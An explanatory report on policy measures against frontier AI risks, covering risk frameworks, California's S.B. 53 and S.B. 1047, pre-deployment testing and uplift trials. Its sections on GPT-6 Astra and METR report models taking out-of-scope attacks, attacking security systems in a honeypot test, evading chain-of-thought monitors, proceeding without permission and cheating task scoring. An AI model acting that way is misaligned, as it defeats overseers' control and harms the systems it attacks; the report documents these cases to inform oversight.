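# Common policy measures against frontier AI risks: risk management frameworks, pre-deployment assessment, security standards, independent audits and federal privacy law

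## What are frontier AI risks, and which measures are commonly proposed against them?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These models can write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks for users. People fear harms ranging from forged images and fraud to biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and the companies that build the models have proposed many measures against these risks. The most common are risk management frameworks, assessments before release, security standards, independent audits and, in the United States, a federal privacy law.

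### The basic terms

A model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which software adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program performs well on a large body of data. These numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model outside the control of the developer, the company or other organization that trained it.

In an early definition, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety (*Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. They wrote "could" because many of the practices they proposed begin before anybody knows what a given model can do. They excluded narrow systems, such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, because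 more targeted rules may suit those better. They also acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

Legislators have since settled on a measurable criterion, the computing power used to train a model. California's S.B. 53 of 2025 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI rules (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine American, European and voluntary texts. Caroli and Mehta note that the European Union sets its threshold for the heaviest duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and that its AI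 Office can also designate smaller models.

Compute is a rough guide to capability. According to estimates that CSIS cites, only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos is not on that list, although the company had by then kept it from general release because of its ability to find security holes in software. Either Mythos took less compute than California's threshold, or outsiders had no good estimate of how much it took. Both possibilities are a problem for a rule that uses compute as its starting point.

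California's S.B. 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This excludes internal use, but a developer can use a model internally to write code or help with research long before any customer sees it, and theft or a malfunction can do damage at that stage too. S.B. 53 therefore separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

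An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. One simple kind gives an AI system real software and counts the flaws it finds. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts. Such a score is one input to an assessment, but it is not enough to determine how much harm the model would do in the world, which also depends on safeguards, users and defenders.

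### Near-term and catastrophic risks

Near-term risks are harms that AI systems already cause or could cause now. For example, people use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and software that screens job applicants may discriminate by rejecting one group more often than another with the same qualifications. Colorado's legislators wrote their AI act for "high-risk" systems like this screening software, whoever builds them. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) contrasts that approach with California's focus on the developers of the largest models.

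Catastrophic risks are risks of very large harm from one event or system. For example, a model might give a novice the expert help needed to make a biological weapon. Several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule this out through testing. A system might also come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio's team judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

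The evidence for the two kinds of risk differs. Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, though systematic data on their frequency and severity remain scarce. For risks from future capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. People have to decide whether to act against a first catastrophe without data on past ones, so they can look at the same evidence and disagree widely about the odds.

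American state laws typically set the harm threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. S.B. 53 counts serious injuries towards the 50. It also requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

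Large-scale fraud is hard to classify as either a near-term problem or a catastrophic risk. Criminals who use a chatbot to write better scam letters are a near-term problem, however much they steal in total. But the list of crimes in AGORA's copy of S.B. 53 includes "theft by false pretense", so a model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion on its own would legally count as a catastrophe. The act's definitions don't make clear whether ten thousand small thefts in one automated campaign are a "single incident".

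Cyberattacks are even harder to classify. Criminal groups and state-backed attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and an attack on a power grid could be catastrophic. But under S.B. 53, an attack that humans direct using a model as a tool falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage it does, because the relevant clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. Slow harms are also hard to classify. If reliance on AI gradually weakens people's judgement, there is no single event with a death toll to count. The European code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering this harm than any American bill does, because it includes a category of societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

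Bengio's team avoids these difficulties by sorting risks by cause (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), so scams and bioweapons both fall under malicious use. The division by size and date is still worth keeping because advocates and legislators have mostly split along it.

### The five measures

A risk management framework is an organisation's written procedure for identifying, measuring, reducing and accepting risks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own version for severe risks. It ties safeguards to capability thresholds, so that once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections have to be in place.

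A pre-deployment assessment is meant to examine a model's capabilities, safeguards and likely effects before release. Each new model needs its own assessment, while the company's risk management framework stays in force from one model to the next.

Security standards set out how a developer should secure its computers and buildings and control staff access, so that outside attackers and employees cannot steal or alter a model's weights. Without such standards, the other precautions lose much of their value, because a thief has no reason to keep the developer's safeguards in place.

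In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer's claims are true. It uses non-public information to compare what the company says and does with a standard. According to CSIS, Bengio said that companies should not "grade their own homework".

A federal privacy law would govern what anyone may do with personal data. Most proposals include data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The law would apply to hospitals, shops and data brokers as well as AI developers.

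Support for the five measures is uneven. All nine texts in the CSIS comparison include a safety framework, some form of publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Eight include security measures; the exception is a model law that Anthropic proposed. The texts differ on mandatory third-party checks, which legislators in New York and California wrote into their bills and later removed, while Illinois kept them. The comparison does not include a general privacy law. That measure comes from a debate about data that predates frontier AI, and it is on the list because proposals that start from near-term harm include it.

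### What makes the measures incremental

An incremental measure is a duty to examine, document, secure or disclose that leaves the developer free to build and release. Analysts at the California State Assembly described an earlier draft of S.B. 53 similarly, saying that it set no particular standards for safety plans and only required large developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The final act is somewhat stricter, since a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. But the developer still writes the framework, and can make compliance easy by committing to little.

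Stronger measures take some of the decision to train or release a model away from the developer, or make that decision financially riskier. Under licensing, a company needs permission before it releases a model and perhaps before it trains one. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), an advocacy group's recommendations to Congress, combined licences with auditors who could prohibit a release, and put the burden of proving that a system is suitable on its developer. It also called for strict liability for the most advanced systems, so that a developer would pay for the harm they cause even if it had taken reasonable care. Such liability could make a release too expensive to risk, even though it wouldn't prohibit one. Mandatory shutdown rules require developers to be able to switch a model off, and a pause stops training or release for a set period or until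 a condition is met.

The best-known bill to go beyond incremental measures was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or S.B. 1047. Much of it was the familiar package. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against sophisticated attackers, assess it before release and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The California Legislature then added several things that later state laws dropped:

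- Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", ending training and stopping every copy of the model under its control.
- No developer could release a model, or put it to ordinary use internally, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.
- Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to shut those customers down.

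Under S.B. 1047, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If the training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Developers would not have needed a license. They would have judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state could have gone to court if it disagreed.

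Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that a threshold based on cost and compute could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

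Adding other triggers would answer the first objection. In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute proposed that compute, number of parameters, amount of training data and benchmark scores each be sufficient to bring a model under scrutiny. The second objection is harder to meet for general-purpose models, because the same system may serve schools, hospitals, banks and armies, and a rule based only on the setting has no obvious starting point. Newsom's later conduct suggests that the size threshold was not decisive in his veto. S.B. 53, which he signed exactly a year later, keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. It drops the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the compulsory audit and the duties on computing clusters.

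### From voluntary promises to statutes, 2023–2026

In 2023 stronger measures had wide support, including from industry. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. That July leading American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security, and in the autumn President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the compute threshold that most state bills later borrowed. The UK Government reported that 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024; the number later rose to 20. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to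 develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This amounted to a conditional pause, but each company set its own thresholds and no authority could enforce the commitment.

The first American statutes on frontier models followed in 2025. After his veto, Newsom had asked for expert advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach based on transparency, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. California's S.B. 53 became law that September and New York's RAISE Act in December, while the Trump administration was trying to limit state regulation. Federal interest returned in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but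 settled in June for a voluntary scheme. CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, which would adopt the core duties of the state laws and ban states from regulating AI development for three years.

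## How does a risk management framework work?

A risk management framework is a cycle that an organisation repeats for as long as it builds or uses a system. Its staff identify what could go wrong, set a limit on acceptable risk, measure how close the system comes to that limit and add safeguards. They then judge what risk remains, decide whether to go ahead, monitor what happens and revise the procedure.

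Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications. The risk is that the software will reject women more often than equally qualified men. For a threshold, the employer can use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American regulators have used since 1978. Under this rule, a pass rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's is a warning sign. The employer runs old applications through the software and finds that 30% of men pass and 21% of women, a ratio of 70%. It removes a criterion that penalises career breaks, and the ratio rises to 87%. A named manager then decides whether the remaining gap is acceptable, and someone checks the results every month after launch. Each step is easier than it would be for a frontier model, because hiring discrimination has an agreed measure, a long record and a threshold that the employer didn't choose.

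### General frameworks

The best-known American framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for organisations of any kind. It has four functions, called "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". Under "govern", an organisation writes its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under "map", it describes the system, its setting and the people it could harm. Under "measure", it tests the system and tracks the risks. Under "manage", it ranks the risks, treats them and responds when something goes wrong. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks, from help with weapons to confidently stated falsehoods, and more than 200 suggested actions.

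NIST leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation. It advises developers to stop until they can manage any catastrophic risks that are present, but it gives no probability at which a risk counts as present. The list of harms can also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would narrow what an organisation looks for under "map" but leave the four functions unchanged.

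ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers similar topics, and outsiders can certify that a company meets it. The company has to assess its AI risks, plan how to treat them and consider the effects of its systems on individuals and society. It then goes through a list of 38 controls and gives a reason for adopting or omitting each one. After that, it has to carry out internal audits and management reviews and correct any problems they find. A certificate shows that this management system exists and works, but not that any particular model is safe. Two companies that accept very different levels of risk can both obtain one.

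### What a frontier safety framework adds

A general framework starts from how a system is used, as in the hiring example. A frontier safety framework starts from what the model can do, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Frontier frameworks don't cover fraud and discrimination, which other policies address. The developer also makes its promises before the model exists, and may promise to delay a release or further training until the protections are in place.

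Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The original version specified the protections required at each level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

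The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out this approach as a fixed sequence of steps for developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs the code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and states which tiers are unacceptable. It then uses model tests and other evidence to estimate how likely and severe the harm is, leaving a margin for error. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The developer chooses the tiers, but it must explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model.

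One company may therefore run the same model through two procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) addresses European and Californian rules and depends on their compute thresholds. The company's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on such thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. The lists of risks differ too. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and into its usage policies and misuse investigations (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), whereas manipulation is one of the four risks that the European code requires companies to cover.

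### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026 shows every step of the cycle, because the company published much of its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either too sudden or too permanent to repair afterwards. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the state laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

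OpenAI had also set thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. The company needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

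The measurement took about a month. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This trigger is cautious because uncertainty alone is enough to bring in precautions. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. But the model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

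OpenAI also had experts direct Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The company could not rely on a test score to decide this. It had to judge whether the evidence was enough, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and its published examples were one browser and one operating system. It chose the more cautious classification.

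The safeguards had to deal with both malicious users and a model that exceeds its instructions. Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted network access and monitored every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors look for suspicious activity inside the model as it generates text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to avoid such a large expense.

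OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but the framework did not trigger that pause. The pause followed a July incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face; Astra was not involved. Under the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical capability, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After 7 August, however, the company paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. Perhaps it regarded those requirements as the missing standard, or perhaps it thought that a finding of "cannot rule out" did not yet trigger the rule. Its August announcements don't make clear which, so an outsider cannot tell whether it followed the rule or reinterpreted it.

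### Judging the remaining risk

Before release, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this standard as almost empty, since anyone would want risk sufficiently minimised at any level of danger. OpenAI's figures for Astra show the difficulty. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

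Other safeguards, such as programs that scan conversations for abuse, back up the model's own refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that these catch nine out of ten of the requests the model fails to refuse. An attacker would then succeed in 0.85% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0085)^100, or about 57%. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI can ban suspicious accounts and tricking the model is far from enough to carry out an attack. But "sufficiently" has to mean some chance of severe harm over some period, and OpenAI has published neither the chance nor the period.

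A safety case would make this judgement easier to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" for training runs, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. A safety case for Astra would have to make a claim, such as that the model will not attack systems outside its task, and connect it to evidence that the claim holds in real use.

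The evidence on that claim was mixed. OpenAI built a "honeypot" test in which a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. Sometimes Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

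Both results can be true. The British figure counts completed attacks, so a more skilful model would score higher even if it were no more inclined to attack. UK AISI also acknowledged that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. OpenAI's test resembled an incident that the company had just spent weeks responding to, so good behaviour there may not extend to other situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its technical report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to explain how the test related to training. The company also added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

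OpenAI had disclosed another weakness on the day of release. The company's monitoring depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. It was therefore harder to monitor than Sol, although OpenAI had released it with stronger monitoring.

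### The decision and what followed

Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Everyone involved belongs to the company or the foundation that controls it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the board committee, called the Safety and Security Committee, supposedly has an effective right to approve the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. The group considers the July incident the most significant test of this arrangement so far.

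On 3 September OpenAI released Astra but at first limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The company planned to extend access to defenders, who could use these capabilities to find and repair flaws. A restricted release is an option between full release and no release, and its value depends on how well the developer vets customers and how long the restrictions last. On 5 November OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model it also rated Critical and had built to find and exploit flaws, and planned to offer it within weeks to all approved customers of its top access tier, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

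OpenAI also announced in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing Preparedness Framework. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now regarded training without live internet access as the responsible approach. These changes put more of the cycle before release, a stage the 2023 version had emphasized less.

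OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, but it would also carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

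This is good evidence that an internal review can stop a product, even one with a launch date. It is weaker evidence that capability thresholds can. Astra crossed the company's highest threshold and was still released to the public four weeks after the first warning, because OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI withheld Astra's successor because of its behaviour, but has not published the level of deception or overreach at which it would refuse a release. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent in scope and letting it push through obstacles, and another company could weigh the same test results differently.

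### Thresholds that the developer can change

Both Astra decisions relied on thresholds described in words, whereas regulators in other industries use numbers. For airliners, they usually expect the chance of a catastrophic system failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. An equivalent for AI might be a maximum yearly probability that a model contributes to an attack with more than 1,000 deaths. Developers reasonably object that aircraft engineers have failure rates for parts and decades of accident records, while nobody has comparable data on AI-enabled attacks, so a precise number could be just a guess. But a developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it writes one down. Even a rough range would let outsiders see how much risk the company thinks it is taking, and criticise that estimate if later evidence contradicts it.

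The larger problem is that the developer can change the thresholds or the promises attached to them. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its RSP. The old policy committed the company to pausing if its protections fell behind its models. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. It also provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for safety work, and for regular Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine.

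Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the protections for very capable models, above all security against the best-resourced states, might be impossible for one company without government help. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as capabilities grew, but they had moved slowly. Its central argument was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models.

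Chris Painter, policy director of the evaluation organisation METR, told TIME that the change was understandable, but he worried about losing the tripwire in the old policy, under which a certain capability could force a halt. Without one, danger can rise gradually, with no single step alarming enough to stop for. Making a pause depend on a lead is also a problem, because at most one company can be well ahead of all the others. If every developer adopted this condition, nearly all of them would be free to continue in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

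Anthropic's argument is strongest against long pauses by one company, which competitors could outlast, and weaker against short ones. In 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development while its rivals were free to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI still released the model within weeks, so the episode shows that a leading developer can withstand a brief stop, but not that one would accept a year-long stop.

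Since April 2025, OpenAI has also been able to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk landscape had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its protections at a higher level than the competitor's. The announcement would at least make a retreat visible. Anthropic also publishes its revisions, and not all of them have loosened its policy. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, in April 2026, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By July the company had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months, so anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a promise first has to establish which version was in force at the time.

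### Do companies follow their frameworks?

Several groups score the companies, each on different measures. The simplest measure is whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks this for the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve had published one by late 2025.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so the novelty of the problem cannot explain many of the low scores, because competitors had already found better practices. Almost all the companies failed to give a numerical level of acceptable risk, to specify capabilities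 that would make them pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. The percentages depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria, and companies might reasonably dispute the comparison with older industries. The three gaps are easier to verify, because anyone can check the frameworks for the missing passages.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses more than companies' frameworks. Its staff collect public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies were in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The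 grades summarise expert opinion, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, so the grades are more useful for comparing companies than for estimating how safe any of them is.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the conduct of 16 companies against commitments they had made from 2023 onwards, using what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies received zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which could reflect either weak security or good security that a company preferred not to describe.

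Scores based on public documents therefore reward disclosure and can miss failures the company has not noticed. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had a detailed framework and monitored the internal work it considered most dangerous. OpenAI disclosed only afterwards that this monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. According to Fortune (2026), the company learned of the attack a week after it happened. Nobody could have found the monitoring gap by reading the framework, because finding it required access to the company's systems to compare the list of runs with the list of monitors.

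## What can an assessment before deployment show?

Applying any threshold in a risk management framework requires measuring how close a model is to it. Measurement before release is called pre-deployment assessment, a term that covers three very different methods. Developers and governments test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Researchers run trials with volunteers to see whether access to a model makes people better at dangerous tasks. Banks, employers and public agencies study one intended use of a system to see whom it could harm. These methods can't substitute for one another, since testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons, for example, doesn't show whether using it to make lending decisions would be unfair.

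### Testing the model

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, some tools and a limit on time or computing power, and count how many tasks it completes. They want to know the most the model can do, so they try to remove whatever might hold it back. Otherwise a model that refuses to write an attack can look like one that can't. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give the American government's testers versions with reduced safeguards or none for this reason.

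In red-teaming, the safeguards usually stay on and the testers act as attackers trying to get round them. The testers list the methods that worked, sometimes with a success rate. Astra, for example, failed to refuse one in twelve forbidden cyber requests. Both kinds of test suit risks in which the model does most of the harmful work itself, such as cyberattacks or actions outside its instructions.

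In spring 2026 UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (versions saved at different points in its development) on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The task was a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The earlier checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10.

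Ten runs is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one. If the two were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The runs are therefore weak evidence that the model improved between checkpoints. They do establish that the model can carry out this attack in the simulation, because a single complete run is enough to show that.

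Failed runs could not have shown that Mythos lacked this ability, because a model that fails may succeed with better tools, a better prompt or a larger budget. A capability evaluation therefore gives a minimum for what a model can do, and that minimum may not apply outside the test. UK AISI's range had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-guarded company.

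Even the scoring can be disputed. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) to over 270 hours (nearly seven weeks of work), depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by getting credit without doing the task as intended.

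Neither way of scoring is clearly right. Counting a run as a success when the model cheated overstates its skill, because it hasn't done the task. But counting the run as a failure may understate that skill, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and safety assessors should also care about its ability to find loopholes in a scoring system. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. A 24-fold range for one model a year later suggests that this was still true, at least for long tasks. If an assessor reports only one number, readers can't see how much it depends on the scoring choice.

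### Measuring what people gain from a model

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people carry out a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. This shows more than testing the model's knowledge alone, since a model can answer hard questions about virology and still be of little use to somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. The method suits risks in which a person has to do something difficult with the model's advice, especially making biological weapons.

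*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of this kind, run in summer 2025 with 153 novices. One group could use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from genetic material. Four people (5.2%) in the group with LLMs completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The group with LLMs did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

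The trial is a useful check on test scores, because it showed that models that did well on written biology questions had not turned beginners into competent virologists. But it is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with models to 6 points higher. The models could have nearly doubled the completion rate, and the researchers might well have missed it. A larger trial would narrow the interval but would cost more and take longer to organise.

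Uplift trials are slow. The volunteers worked from June to August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out. A developer that ran a similar trial on each new model would have to delay every release by months or rely on results from the previous model. An uplift trial is therefore more useful for checking whether cheaper tests predict real danger than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

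### Assessing a particular use

An impact assessment starts with a decision that someone wants a system to make. The assessor describes the system's purpose, its training data and the people it will affect, and tests whether it treats groups of them differently. The assessor then documents the expected harms, the changes made to reduce them and the reasons for going ahead or not. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, compared American proposals from 2021 to 2023 and found this approach in many of them. Several would have required companies to send their assessments to a government agency, and Senator Ron Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required summaries to be published.

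Suppose a bank wants a model to decide who gets a loan. It runs the model on 10,000 old loans, for which it knows who repaid. Among borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 8% of men and 16% of women. The bank then looks for the cause and corrects it, as the employer did with its hiring software.

The bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so if its staff used to turn good applicants away unfairly, those applicants are missing from the test. The bank can partly correct for this after launch by watching approval rates and complaints, or by lending to a small random sample of people the model would refuse. None of this is easy, but the harm is frequent, and a few thousand cases are enough to reveal a gap of 8 percentage points.

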